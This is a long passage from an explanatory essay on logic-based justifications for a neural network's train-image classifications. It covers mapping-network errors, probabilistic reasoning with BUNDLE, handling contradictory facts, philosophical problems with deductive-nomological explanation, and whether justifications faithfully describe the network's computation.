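The result for NN_B is better than one might expect from the accuracy of its mapping networks. If the mapping networks for PassengerTrain, LongTrain and FreightTrain made errors independently, all three would be right for only about 87% of images. The comparison is rough because the tests used different mixtures of images, but a difference makes sense because a justification can be correct even when one of the mapping networks is wrong. For example, if a mapping network fails to detect that a passenger train is also long, the justification based on PassengerTrain is still correct.

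The test did not include outputs such as "not type B". It also included no images of other types, so it could not show how often a false "type B" would receive a justification. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite expect more failures in less controlled settings, where the mapping networks may be less accurate and suitable concepts harder to choose.

### False and missing premises

Suppose image i₅ shows a train of two short passenger cars. It is a passenger train and therefore of type B, but the mapping networks instead detect LongTrain and FreightTrain. The reasoner then produces the same derivation as for the long freight train in i₁. The derivation is valid and its conclusion is true, but the train is neither long nor a freight train. The reasoner can't detect the mistake because it checks only entailment. A person can detect it by looking at the wagons if the concepts are visible and the person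 knows what they mean.

Missing a concept is worse than leaving a gap in the facts, because the concept's negation is added to the facts as a false statement. If the mapping network for FreightTrain misses the concept in i₁, the facts are LongTrain(i₁), ¬FreightTrain(i₁) and ¬PassengerTrain(i₁). With the definitions of LongFreightTrain and TypeB, these entail that i₁ is *not* of type B. They therefore justify the opposite of the main network's correct output, which itself has no justification. If the users had left FreightTrain(i₁) undecided, the facts and definitions would entail neither TypeB(i₁) nor its negation.

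This probably accounts for most of the 3.0% of images for which NN_B's output had no justification. With the four concepts chosen for NN_B, a derivation of type B needs either PassengerTrain or both LongTrain and FreightTrain. The mapping networks for PassengerTrain and FreightTrain each erred on more than 5% of their test images. For NN_A, either WarTrain or EmptyTrain is enough, and the mapping networks for both were over 99% accurate.

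An output can also lack a justification when all the facts are true. If the theory did not contain the axiom that two freight wagons make a freight train, facts about wagons would not establish that i₁ is a freight train. A justification would also be missing if nobody had trained mapping networks for the concepts it needs. Such gaps affect every image of the same kind, whereas errors by mapping networks are likely to be more scattered. Many unjustified outputs for similar images are therefore a reason to examine the theory or the choice of concepts. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite suggest using their method to look for missing axioms in this way.

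### Errors by the main network

Image i₆ shows two short freight wagons, so the train is not of type B, but NN_B outputs that it is. If the concept facts are correct, they entail the true label, ¬TypeB(i₆), and the output has no justification. The disagreement could warn a user not to trust the output, but the warning would be unreliable. NN_B is wrong about one time in a hundred, and its mapping networks are wrong several times as often, so most disagreements would come from errors in the mapping networks.

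The warning may also fail to appear, because the mapping networks depend on the same activations as the output. If these activations represent a third wagon that isn't in the image, the mapping network for LongTrain may detect a long train. The false output then has a justification that looks just like the one for i₁.

Whether LongTrain(i₆) is a mistake depends on whether it is meant to describe the image or what the network perceived in it. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite draw this distinction in *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*. They point out that adding a passenger car to an image may not show how a network responds to passenger cars, because the network may misinterpret the new image. LongTrain(i₆) is false of the image but could accurately describe what NN_B perceived, in which case it would help explain the error. The 2021 test compared facts with the images, so it would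 have counted such a fact as incorrect.

### Contradictory facts

Image i₃ shows a train with one empty wagon. Suppose that the mapping networks for NN_A correctly detect an empty train but also report a freight wagon. The theory rules this out:

- EmptyTrain(i₃)
- (∃has.FreightWagon)(i₃)
- EmptyTrain ≡ ∀has.(EmptyWagon ⊔ Locomotive) ⊓ ∃has.EmptyWagon
- EmptyWagon ⊓ FreightWagon ⊑ ⊥
- FreightWagon ⊑ Wagon
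- Wagon ⊓ Locomotive ⊑ ⊥

In an empty train, the freight wagon would have to be an empty wagon or a locomotive. The axioms exclude both, so no interpretation makes all six statements true.

No interpretation satisfies all six statements, so they entail everything, including that the train is of types A, B and C and that it is of none of these types. Removing any one of the six restores consistency and blocks these derivations. The set is therefore a minimal justification, under the 2021 definition, for whatever the main network outputs.

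Zese, Lamma and Riguzzi (2023), in *Exploiting Uncertainty for Querying Inconsistent Description Logics Knowledge Bases*, avoid this by requiring a justification to be consistent. They note that ordinary reasoners either don't answer questions about contradictory statements or only identify the axioms responsible. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite mention inconsistent justifications as a risk but don't report how many they found. Inconsistent justifications may explain some of NN_A's mixed results, because its four concepts include both EmptyTrain and the presence of a freight wagon, and the latter was the least accurate.

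A theory reveals a conflict between facts only if its axioms rule out their combination. No train labelled as rural in the collection has a long wagon, so if a train is reported as rural and as having a long wagon, at least one of those facts must be wrong. But the axiom about rural trains is one-way, so the two facts are consistent with the theory and the mistake goes unnoticed.

Conflicts are likely to be common outside the train images. *Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) presents AGAIN, which predicts concepts and a class, then checks them against logical rules to detect tampering with the input. Even without tampering, the predicted concepts rarely satisfy all the rules.

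### Assigning probabilities to facts

A program that turns a mapping network's output into a yes or no treats 0.51 and 0.99 alike. The RevelioNN library instead keeps the numbers as probabilities. Agafonov and Ponomarev pass them to BUNDLE, a reasoner that Riguzzi, Lamma and colleagues presented in *BUNDLE* (2013). It follows a set of rules called DISPONTE, which Cota, Zese and colleagues describe in *A Framework for Reasoning on Probabilistic Description Logics* (2020):

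1. Give each uncertain statement a probability and treat all other statements as certain.
2. Include or leave out each uncertain statement, independently of the others. Each combination of choices is a "world".
3. Multiply the probabilities of the choices to get the probability of the world.
4. Add up the probabilities of all worlds that entail the conclusion.

Take i₄, whose train is of type B both as a passenger train and as a long freight train. Suppose the probabilities are 0.9 for LongTrain, 0.8 for FreightTrain and 0.5 for PassengerTrain, and that the theory is certain. There are eight worlds:

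| Facts included | Probability | Is type B entailed? |
|---|---|---|
| Long, Freight, Passenger | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36 | Yes |
| Long, Freight | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36 | Yes |
| Long, Passenger | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09 | Yes |
| Freight, Passenger | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04 | Yes |
| Passenger | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 | Yes |
| Long | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09 | No |
| Freight | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04 | No |
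| None | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 | No |

The probability of type B is the total of the first five rows, 0.86.

The number of worlds doubles with each uncertain statement, so BUNDLE works from the justifications instead. The one based on LongTrain and FreightTrain has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the one based on PassengerTrain has 0.5. Their sum, 1.22, is too high because it counts the world with all three facts twice. BUNDLE therefore splits the possibilities into cases that do not overlap:

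- PassengerTrain is included: 0.5.
- PassengerTrain is left out, but LongTrain and FreightTrain are included: 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36.

Together these give 0.86 again.

Treating justifications as independent events gives the wrong probability when they share an uncertain statement. Cota and colleagues illustrate this with *Crime and Punishment*. Raskolnikov killed Alyona with probability 0.6 and Lizaveta with probability 0.7. Anyone who has killed is certainly a nihilist, and the axiom that nihilists are great men has probability 0.2. The two justifications for Raskolnikov's greatness therefore have probabilities 0.12 and 0.14, which would combine to about 0.24 if they were independent. Because both rely on the axiom about nihilists, the correct result is 0.2 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.176.

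This calculation is trivial for trains but can become slow. In one of Cota and colleagues' artificial tests, the fastest configuration took 0.34 seconds for a conclusion with 256 justifications. With 1,024 justifications, every configuration exceeded the ten-minute limit.

Agafonov and Ponomarev use the probabilities to rank justifications. In an example with drawings of geometric shapes, the mapping network detects a star with probability 0.9999995 and an ellipse with probability 0.99963. The justification that uses both facts has a "degree of belief" of 0.99963, the product of their probabilities. For i₄, the long freight justification would come first. All else being equal, this ranking favours justifications with fewer uncertain facts, because each additional one lowers the product.

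RevelioNN still makes a yes-or-no choice for each concept before it calculates, entering either the concept or its negation with the corresponding probability. If the mapping network's output for PassengerTrain fell just below the threshold, RevelioNN would enter the negation. The justification based on PassengerTrain would then disappear, and the probability of type B would fall from 0.86 to 0.72.

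### What the probabilities mean

In DISPONTE, leaving out a fact does not make it false. The 14% is the total probability of the worlds in which the facts don't settle whether i₄ is type B. The probability of ¬TypeB(i₄) is 0 because no fact in the example supports it. Zese and colleagues interpret the number attached to a statement as the probability that there is evidence for it, not the probability that it is true. Two independent pieces of evidence with probabilities p and q give a combined probability of 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

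This rule can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a third mapping network assigns LongFreightTrain a probability of 0.7 for i₁, alongside the 0.9 for LongTrain and 0.8 for FreightTrain. DISPONTE would combine the 0.7 with the product of the other two, 0.72, and give type B a probability of about 0.92. But all three mapping networks respond to the same wagons through the same main network, so the third output may add almost no new evidence.

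The outputs of mapping networks may also be poor estimates of probability. The 2021 mapping networks were trained on sets in which half of the images had the concept. Suppose that in such a set, an output of 0.9 for LongTrain is right nine times out of ten. If only one train in ten is long where people later use the network, the same output would be right only half the time, and the probability should be 0.5. BUNDLE cannot detect this error, so users would have to check the probabilities on a representative set of labelled images and correct them.

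### Dependence between facts

The figure of 0.72 for LongTrain and FreightTrain assumes that the two facts are independent. Without this assumption, the probability that both are true could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8. Suppose that of 100 images with these same outputs, 90 show long trains and 80 show freight trains. If the 10 trains that aren't long are all among the 20 that aren't freight trains, then 80 are both long and freight. If no train lacks both properties, then 30 lack one of them, which leaves 70 with both. The probability of type B is even more uncertain, and could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1 depending on how PassengerTrain overlaps with the other two facts.

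The facts are unlikely to be independent when they all come from one main network. If missing pixels make a wagon hard to recognise, they affect the activations that several mapping networks receive. In RevelioNN's simultaneous mapping network, the branches for all concepts also share an internal representation, so an error there can affect all of them. The concepts are also related to each other. For example, freight trains have at least two wagons, which makes them more likely to be long.

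Treating dependent facts as independent can also make a calculated probability too low. Suppose a train is certainly long, but its cargo is blurred, so it is either a freight train or a passenger train, each with probability 0.5. The train is type B in both cases, so the probability of type B should be 1, but the calculation gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Assuming independence when training a network with logical constraints also biases the network towards overconfidence, as van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*. In the blurred example, a network might learn under the constraint that the train is either a passenger train or a freight train. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 satisfy the constraint with probability 0.75, and the network can raise this to 1 only by becoming certain of one of the two. RevelioNN's optional semantic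 loss uses this kind of calculation, so mapping networks trained with it may be overconfident.

According to *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025), people adopt the independence assumption mainly because it greatly simplifies computation. One alternative is a mixture, which assumes independence only within each of several situations. Suppose 80% of images like i₄ are clear, and that LongTrain has probability 1 and FreightTrain 0.9 in the clear images, but 0.5 and 0.4 in the rest. The averages are still 0.9 and 0.8, but the probability of both is now 0.8 × 1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.76.

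*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) stresses that independence is a modelling choice. It notes that even a language whose basic random choices are independent can express dependent concepts by giving them a shared cause, such as the clarity of the image. Estimating how strongly the facts depend on each other still requires images labelled with several concepts at once.

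### Probabilities for contradictory facts

Zese and colleagues extend DISPONTE to contradictory statements by ignoring the inconsistent worlds. The probability of a conclusion Q becomes

P(Q | consistent) = P(Q and consistent) / P(consistent).

Suppose the mapping networks for i₃ give EmptyTrain a probability of 0.9 and the freight wagon 0.6. The world with both facts is inconsistent and has probability 0.54. The world with only EmptyTrain has probability 0.36, and the consistent worlds total 0.46. The probability of type A is therefore 0.36/0.46 ≈ 0.78. The probability of a freight wagon falls from 0.6 to 0.06/0.46 ≈ 0.13, and types B and C no longer follow.

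The result is undefined if every world is inconsistent, which would happen if both facts were certain. Zese and colleagues treat the probability of inconsistency, here 0.54, as a measure of how contradictory the statements are. This probability should accompany the result, since 0.78 alone does not show that there is a conflict.

### Adding missing facts

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite name abduction, belief revision and paraconsistent reasoning as known approaches to failures of this kind but do not develop them. Abduction adds the fewest facts needed to derive the output without creating a contradiction. If there were no mapping network for FreightTrain, the facts for i₁ would be LongTrain(i₁) and ¬PassengerTrain(i₁), and adding FreightTrain(i₁) would complete the derivation. Adding TypeB(i₁) would also complete the derivation but explain nothing, so users must specify which concepts the program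 may add.

Abduction alone can't correct a concept that a mapping network has missed. If the network missed FreightTrain, for example, ¬FreightTrain(i₁) is already among the facts, and adding FreightTrain(i₁) would contradict it. A program would have to remove the negation first.

The greater danger is that abduction starts from the output and looks for facts that would support it. For i₆, where NN_B misclassifies two short freight wagons as a type B train, a program without a fact about length could add LongTrain(i₆). The output would then follow from the theory, which would hide the main network's error. An added fact should therefore stay marked as a hypothesis until someone checks it against the image. If it is true, the mapping networks missed it; otherwise, the output needs another explanation, and the main network may be wrong.

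A program can also propose missing axioms. *NeurOWL* (2026) uses a language model to assess whether a general statement of the form "every A is a B" is plausible, given an incomplete ontology, and to find axioms that would entail it. Where possible, it adds at most two axioms per round so that the explanation relies mainly on what people have already written. An axiom that makes many of a neural network's outputs derivable could fill a gap in the theory, but it could equally describe a systematic mistake by the network. If NN_B wrongly classified all short freight trains as type B, the axiom "short freight trains are of type B" would justify every error. Experts should accept an axiom because it is true of the domain, regardless of how many outputs it justifies.

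### Removing conflicting facts

Belief revision removes as few facts as possible to restore consistency. For i₃, removing either EmptyTrain or the freight wagon is enough, so the number of removals does not determine which one to remove. The probabilities favour keeping EmptyTrain.

Removing the fewest facts can be less plausible than removing more. Suppose the mapping networks assign probability 0.99 to an empty train, 0.6 to a freight wagon and 0.6 to a passenger car. EmptyTrain conflicts with both other facts, so removing it alone resolves both conflicts. If the facts are independent, the world that keeps only the other two has probability 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0036. The world that keeps only EmptyTrain has probability 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 0.158, which is 44 times as high, even though it requires removing two facts.

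A program should not use the main network's output to choose which contradictory fact to keep, because always preserving the output would hide the errors that a user most needs to see. If the train in i₃ actually had a freight wagon and no passenger car, and NN_A wrongly classified it as type A, keeping EmptyTrain would justify the wrong output. Keeping the freight wagon would instead leave the output unjustified and reveal a possible error.

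### Reasoning with the conflict in place

Paraconsistent reasoning keeps contradictory facts but changes the rules of inference so that a contradiction no longer entails every statement. In some paraconsistent logics, a statement can be both true and false. The contradiction about the freight wagon would then not entail that i₃ is a type C train.

Methods based on repairs have a similar effect while keeping ordinary entailment. Zese and colleagues define a repair as a largest possible selection of facts that is consistent with the theory, in the sense that no other fact can be added back. Suppose the remaining mapping networks for i₃ find no reinforced car and no war train. There are two repairs, one with EmptyTrain and one with the freight wagon, and both contain the two absences. Three standards then determine what follows:

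| Standard | Requirement | Example for i₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Brave | At least one repair entails the conclusion | The train is of type A |
| AR | Every repair entails it | The train has a wagon |
| IAR | The facts common to all repairs entail it | The train is not a war train |

Each example meets the standard in its row but none of the stricter ones below it. Type A meets only the Brave standard because it depends on the disputed fact. Types B and C meet none of the standards.

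With these methods, a program need not decide which fact is wrong, but users who see only the conclusion can still miss a fault. For example, if several separately trained mapping networks all report both an empty train and a freight wagon, the main network's activations may contain signs of both, and its output for that image deserves suspicion. Zese and colleagues' extended reasoners can return the justifications for a conclusion along with those for the inconsistency. For i₃, a user would see both that EmptyTrain supports type A with probability 0.78 and which facts and axioms contradict each other.

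## When a valid derivation fails to explain

A justification can fail to answer "why?" even when every statement in it is true and necessary. Philosophers of science have collected such cases for decades as counterexamples to an influential account of scientific explanation, which has almost the same structure as a minimal-entailment explanation.

### The deductive-nomological model

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to derive a description of it from general laws and particular facts. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"). Their first example is a thermometer plunged into hot water, where the mercury drops briefly and then rises. The particular facts are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that it is in hot water. The laws are that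 glass and mercury expand when heated, mercury much more than glass, and that glass conducts heat slowly. The glass therefore expands first and makes more room for the mercury, which drops until it warms and expands too.

An explanation of this kind has to meet four conditions:

- The premises entail the description of the event.
- They include general laws, and the derivation needs these laws.
- Experiment or observation could, at least in principle, test the premises.
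- The premises are true.

Anyone who had known the premises in time could have predicted the event.

The type B derivation for i₁ fits this pattern. LongTrain(i₁) and FreightTrain(i₁) are the particular facts, the two definitions take the place of the laws, and TypeB(i₁) is the conclusion. Hempel and Oppenheim's formal version also admits statements that are true by meaning alone, such as "all fathers are male", so definitions can fill this role even though they may seem unlike laws of nature. Every premise in a justification must be necessary, while their model requires this only of the laws. A justification can also include a false concept fact, which their model does not allow.

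Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2023), in *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, used the model to classify nine papers that connect the internal representations of neural networks with human concepts. A complete explanation of this type takes a theory about how kinds of things relate and applies it to particular data. None of the nine papers offered one. Two came closest by summarising a network's decisions as a decision tree or as logical rules. *Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2022) goes further and concludes that a neural network cannot produce a scientifically valid explanation, because it learns statistically from examples and has no theory from which to deduce anything.

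Minimal-entailment explanations avoid this problem by taking the theory from elsewhere. But the train theory's conclusion, "i₁ is of type B", describes a train. No axiom about wagons entails the statement "NN_B outputs type B", because that statement describes an event in a computer. Holmberg and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in the papers they reviewed, which often leave it unclear whether the goal is to understand the network or the domain.

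### Irrelevant facts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes several arguments that meet the conditions of the model but explain nothing. In Kyburg's 1965 example, a witch touches some salt with her wand. All salt hexed in this way dissolves in water, so this salt dissolves in water. The premises are true and the derivation needs them, but ordinary salt also dissolves, so the hex doesn't explain why this salt does. The philosopher Wesley Salmon held that irrelevant premises ruin an explanation even though they do no harm to an argument.

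To rebuild the case with trains, suppose that they came in different colours and that the theory's only axiom about type B was

BlueTrain ⊓ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain ⊑ TypeB.

The axiom is true, since all long freight trains are of type B. For a blue long freight train, the justification consists of three concept facts and this axiom. The deletion algorithm keeps BlueTrain because the output doesn't follow without it, yet a red long freight train is also of type B. The algorithm only compares subsets of the statements it receives, so it cannot consider a more general axiom that nobody wrote. Minimality therefore depends on the theory. Relevance under the 2021 definition also depends on the theory, and BlueTrain would be relevant here.

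Something similar happened with the theory that DL-Learner most often found for type B. Every derivation from PassengerTrain in that theory depends on ¬EmptyTrain, although no passenger train in the images is empty.

A richer theory helps, but not automatically. If an author adds LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain ⊑ TypeB, this creates a new justification that doesn't mention colour. The old one remains because still none of its four members can be dropped from it. It disappears only if the program keeps the whole theory fixed and minimises the facts alone. Then LongTrain and FreightTrain are enough, and BlueTrain is redundant.

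This remedy requires someone to know the general axiom. Data can help to find it. Salmon proposed that a property is relevant only if it changes the probability of the outcome. Colour is irrelevant by this test if

P(TypeB | long, freight, blue) = P(TypeB | long, freight).

But if every long freight train in the collection is blue, the two probabilities are equal whether or not colour matters, so someone would have to draw a red one to find out.

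Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, gives a recipe for making any irrelevant fact necessary. Suppose that i₁ has a wagon with an open roof, and replace FreightTrain(i₁) in its justification with two statements:

- The train has a wagon with an open roof.
- Either the train has no wagon with an open roof, or it is a freight train.

Both are true, and together they entail that i₁ is a freight train. The entailment needs both, so the open roof is now part of a minimal derivation. In Strevens's own example, a servant's sneeze becomes necessary for deriving a sultan's death from poison.

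Hempel and Oppenheim had already noticed a related trick that would let any law explain any fact. For example, the law that metals conduct heat well, together with the premise "if this law holds for the Eiffel Tower, then Mount Everest is snowcapped", entails that Mount Everest is snowcapped. But someone who accepts the law can verify the added premise only by checking Mount Everest. They therefore required that it be possible to verify the premises about particular facts without verifying the conclusion.

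Users of minimal-entailment explanations can block both tricks by admitting as facts only chosen concepts and their negations, which the mapping networks supply. This protection fails if the vocabulary contains a contrived concept, and an author can name any combination, including "no open roof, or freight". Strevens instead requires each step of a derivation to correspond to a causal influence, which rules out the step from an open roof to freight. Applying this standard requires knowing the causal connections beforehand. A neural network's weights specify its causal connections exactly, but these are connections between activations, not between properties of wagons.

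### Derivations in the wrong direction

When the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length s, where h = s tan θ. Given θ, one can calculate either length from the other. Both derivations satisfy Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, but the shadow's length does not explain the pole's height. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022), which examines accounts of explanation for use in AI, concludes that deductive arguments alone cannot capture this asymmetry.

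The equivalences in the train theory allow the same reversal. These four statements entail LongTrain(i₁), and all of them are necessary:

- TypeB(i₁)
- ¬PassengerTrain(i₁)
- TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain
- LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain

If a main network recognised long trains and a mapping network detected that a train was of type B, a derivation of "the train is long" from "the train is of type B" would count as a justification of the main network's output, even though being of type B is not what makes the train long.

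Replacing the definition of type B with the one-way axiom PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain ⊑ TypeB would block it, but would also make "not type B" impossible to derive. Even then, ¬TypeB(i₂) would entail ¬PassengerTrain(i₂), so a program could still use "not type B" to explain why a train is not a passenger train. A stricter remedy is to rank the concepts, from wagons to whole trains to types, and admit only facts that rank below the output. This ranking is not part of the logic, so an author has to add it.

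Causal models make the direction explicit. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) treats causal explanations as deductive-nomological explanations in which functions lead from causes to effects. A function assigns one output to each input, but several inputs can share an output. For example, many combinations of wagons make a type B train, so the type does not determine the wagons. This difference cannot show the direction in the flagpole case, where each height corresponds to exactly one shadow length at a given angle of the sun, so the modeller must already know that the length depends on the height.

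An experiment can settle whether a pole's height explains the length of its shadow or the reverse. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) follows the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that an explanation answers questions about what would have been different. A longer pole would cast a longer shadow, but the pole stays the same when its shadow lengthens towards evening.

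The philosopher Philip Kitcher tried to derive the direction of explanation without assuming anything about causes. He preferred the system of explanations that derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns of argument. How an object was formed accounts for its size whether or not it casts a shadow, so deriving its size from its shadow adds a pattern without adding conclusions. A standard objection is that Newton's laws let astronomers calculate the planets' present motion from their future motion as easily as their future motion from their present motion. Both calculations use the same kind of premises and cover the same cases, so Kitcher's criterion gives no reason to prefer either.

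The right direction also depends on whether the conclusion is about the domain or the network. Suppose a network estimates the height of flagpoles from photographs that show only their shadows. The shadow explains the estimate, even though it does not explain the height. The same is often true of medical classifiers. A rash may well cause the output "measles", although it does not cause the disease. A program that accepted only derivations from causes to effects in the patient would reject the derivation that best accounts for the output.

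### Derivation by elimination

Suppose that in some collection every train is of type A, B or C. (This is not so in the 2021 study, where a train of two short freight wagons has no type.) Then the following is a justification for the output that image i₇ shows a type B train:

- Train(i₇)
- ¬TypeA(i₇)
- ¬TypeC(i₇)
- Train ⊑ TypeA ⊔ TypeB ⊔ TypeC

All four statements are necessary, but none mentions a property that makes a train type B. The derivation would be the same for a passenger train and a long freight train. It also doesn't explain why the train is type B rather than type A, because it assumes that the train is not type A.

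Forbidding negative facts would exclude this derivation, but it would also exclude some good ones. The justification for i₃, the train with a single empty wagon, also works by elimination, ruling out passenger cars and freight wagons so that only empty wagons remain. This is acceptable because being empty means having no cargo.

A narrower rule that forbade only negative facts about the other outputs would still allow elimination through negative facts about concepts. Together with the definition of type A, the facts that i₇ is neither a war train nor an empty train entail that it is not of type A. Two more negative facts exclude type C in the same way, leaving type B. By Strevens's standard, the final step from three possible types to one would not count as causal. This is less clear for a network that scores each type and outputs the one with the highest score, because low scores for A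 and C then contribute to the output B.

If the theory defines type B and the mapping networks detect the concepts in that definition, there is a second justification, based on what makes the train type B, and a program could show it first. Some outputs have no such definition. A class called "other" contains whatever does not belong elsewhere, so elimination is the only way to explain why something is in it.

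### Outputs that justify themselves

Someone could easily train a mapping network to detect type B itself, since the main network computes its output from the same activations. TypeB(i₁) would then be one of the concept facts, and the set {TypeB(i₁)} would be a justification for the output TypeB(i₁). This set satisfies the formal definition, including minimality, because its only proper subset is the empty set, from which the output does not follow. A program that ranks shorter justifications higher would always choose it.

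The definition of a relevant concept does not prevent this, because it makes TypeB relevant to itself. Without any facts, the theory does not determine whether x is of type B, and adding TypeB(x) settles the question without a contradiction.

Hempel and Oppenheim call such cases complete self-explanation and exclude them because the derivation needs no law. Abduction, which adds missing facts, has the same problem. In an example from *Rethinking Explanations* (2026), one way to derive that Bob was hired is to add that very fact. *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (2026) lists the usual safeguards. The added facts must be consistent with the rest and must not repeat the observation, and sometimes they may use only certain terms. *Signature-Based Abduction for Expressive Description Logics* (2020) develops the restriction on terms, because people often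 want an explanation in different terms from those of the observation.

Such restrictions can make abduction computationally harder, according to *Why not?* (2025). They require little extra computation for justifications, because the concept facts are already given and a program can delete TypeB(i₁) before searching. However, an author could still introduce a synonym. If the theory contained TypeB ≡ Bravo and a mapping network detected Bravo, the justification would have two members and a formally necessary axiom, but it would explain no more than TypeB(i₁) alone.

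Hempel and Oppenheim considered forbidding any overlap in content between the particular facts and the conclusion, and they showed why this would go too far. Let L stand for "i₁ is a long freight train" and B for "i₁ is of type B". Then

- L is equivalent to (L or B) and (L or not B);
- B is equivalent to (L or B) and (not L or B).

The fact and the conclusion share the part "L or B". The other part of the conclusion, "not L or B", follows from the axiom that long freight trains are of type B. So the fact contributes only the part it shares with the conclusion. Hempel and Oppenheim state as a theorem, without proof, that every explanation of a particular event can be divided this way. Some overlap is therefore unavoidable if the particular facts are needed at all. Hempel and Oppenheim found no sharp boundary between acceptable and unacceptable overlap and decided not to draw one.

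### Concepts close to the output

The justifications for type A come close to that boundary. One justification for a war train consists of WarTrain(i) and the definition TypeA ≡ WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain. A reader who doesn't know what a war train is learns only that there are two kinds of type A train and that a war train is one of them. The theory's axiom about war trains is one-way, so nothing about the wagons follows from WarTrain(i). EmptyTrain(i) is just as close to the output but more informative, because the definition of EmptyTrain implies that all the wagons are empty.

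A small input to a mapping network is not a reliable sign that the network is almost copying the output. WarTrain and EmptyTrain needed only a few activations, but the presence of a reinforced car, a concept that describes a single wagon, needed no more than WarTrain.

Users can avoid nearly trivial justifications by allowing only facts about wagons. The output then follows from the presence of a reinforced car and a passenger car, which a reader can check by looking for double walls and circles. This restriction lowers fidelity, as with the learned theories about wagons. The explanations also have no natural end point, since a user can still ask why a wagon counts as reinforced.

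Removing unnecessary detail can make an explanation trivial. Strevens's account of explanation weakens the premises as long as they still causally entail the conclusion. For i₁, the weakest fact that yields type B is that the train is a passenger train or a long freight train, which is the definition of type B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Strevens prevents this by ruling out premises that combine causes that work in very different ways, such as a rock and a sonic boom that could each shatter a bottle. Critics find this requirement vague and doubt that physics provides an objective basis for it. With trains, whoever writes the theory would have to judge whether carrying passengers and carrying freight are too different to combine.

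### When a plausible derivation is enough

Philosophers designed these counterexamples for explanations of why things happen. People also use "explain" to mean giving reasons that support a decision, which the deductive-nomological model was never intended to cover. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite call their derivations justifications, and most of the counterexamples are no longer objections if the purpose is to show that an output is correct. The length of a shadow is a good reason to believe that a flagpole has a certain height. If all blue long freight trains are of type B, then being one is a good reason for the label. Ruling out every other type is also a good reason if the list of types is complete. Only deriving the output from itself gives no reason, because it repeats the claim.

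De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also compare their method to how people sometimes make a choice and look for reasons only when asked. They think an explanation that is meaningful and plausible in human terms is often enough.

Bas van Fraassen offers a more general defence. He argues that an explanation answers a question, and that the context determines which alternatives the questioner has in mind and what kind of information is relevant. In his version of the flagpole case, the height of a tower explains the length of its shadow, but someone chose that height so that the shadow would be a certain length. He suggests that in this context the shadow explains the tower's height. Kitcher and Salmon object that the wish for such a shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height. They add that van Fraassen sets no limit on what can be relevant, so the positions of the planets could explain the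 time of someone's death. He can reply that current science sets the limits, but it gives little guidance when scientists disagree about whether a theory explains something.

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) also opposes the tradition of giving human interests and capacities a marginal role. Holmberg and colleagues adopt a definition from psychology in which someone explains something to someone, and they rely on a domain expert to turn evidence from a network into an explanation. This deals with several of the problems above, because an expert who knows that colour is irrelevant will ignore BlueTrain, and one who knows what war trains are does not need to be told about their wagons.

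A valid derivation works less well as an explanation for people who ask because they don't know. Suppose someone needs a train that is not of type B and reads that this one is of type B because it is long, blue and carries freight. The derivation is valid, its premises are true and every term is familiar, but the reader may wrongly conclude that painting the train red would change its type.

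## Whether a justification describes what the network did

A good reason for calling a train type B may not be the reason the network did so. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the computation that produced the output. A justification can be valid and have true premises without being faithful at all.

### Two networks with the same justification

The main objection to treating a justification as a description of the network has four steps:

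1. The theory, the concept facts and the main network's output determine which justifications exist for an image. The reasoner receives nothing else.
2. Two networks can agree on the output and the concept facts but compute the output differently.
3. If people use the same theory for both, the two networks have exactly the same justifications.
4. A justification alone therefore cannot show which computation took place.

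Only step 2 is open to dispute, and one example is enough to establish it. Imagine a collection without passenger trains, in which smoke rises from every long freight train and from no other train. Two networks have learned to recognise type B from these images. In both, the last hidden layer has three neurons: ℓ is 1 for long trains, f is 1 for freight trains, and s is 1 if there is smoke. Otherwise they are 0. The networks differ only in their final step:

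- The wagon network outputs type B if ℓ + f > 1.5.
- The smoke network outputs type B if s > 0.5.

The wagon network and the smoke network give the same output for every image in the collection, and mapping networks can detect LongTrain and FreightTrain perfectly in either. Both therefore receive the earlier four-member justification for a long freight train such as i₁. It names the two properties that determine the wagon network's output but have no effect on the smoke network's.

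A network may compute ℓ and f without using them to recognise type B. It may need them to recognise other types, or it may have kept them from a pretrained network it started from. A network that learned only to recognise type B might not compute them unless it used them.

NN_C, one of the 2021 train networks, may be a milder case. Its activations indicate length, but the theory gives no way to derive type C from length, so no consistent justification for NN_C's output can include length. If NN_C does use length as a sign of type C, every such justification leaves out part of what the network did.

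A more varied collection of images would reveal that the smoke network relies on smoke. The network would output type B for an empty train with smoke, and no justification for that output would exist if the concept facts were correct. Fidelity measures such disagreements, but only on the images in the collection.

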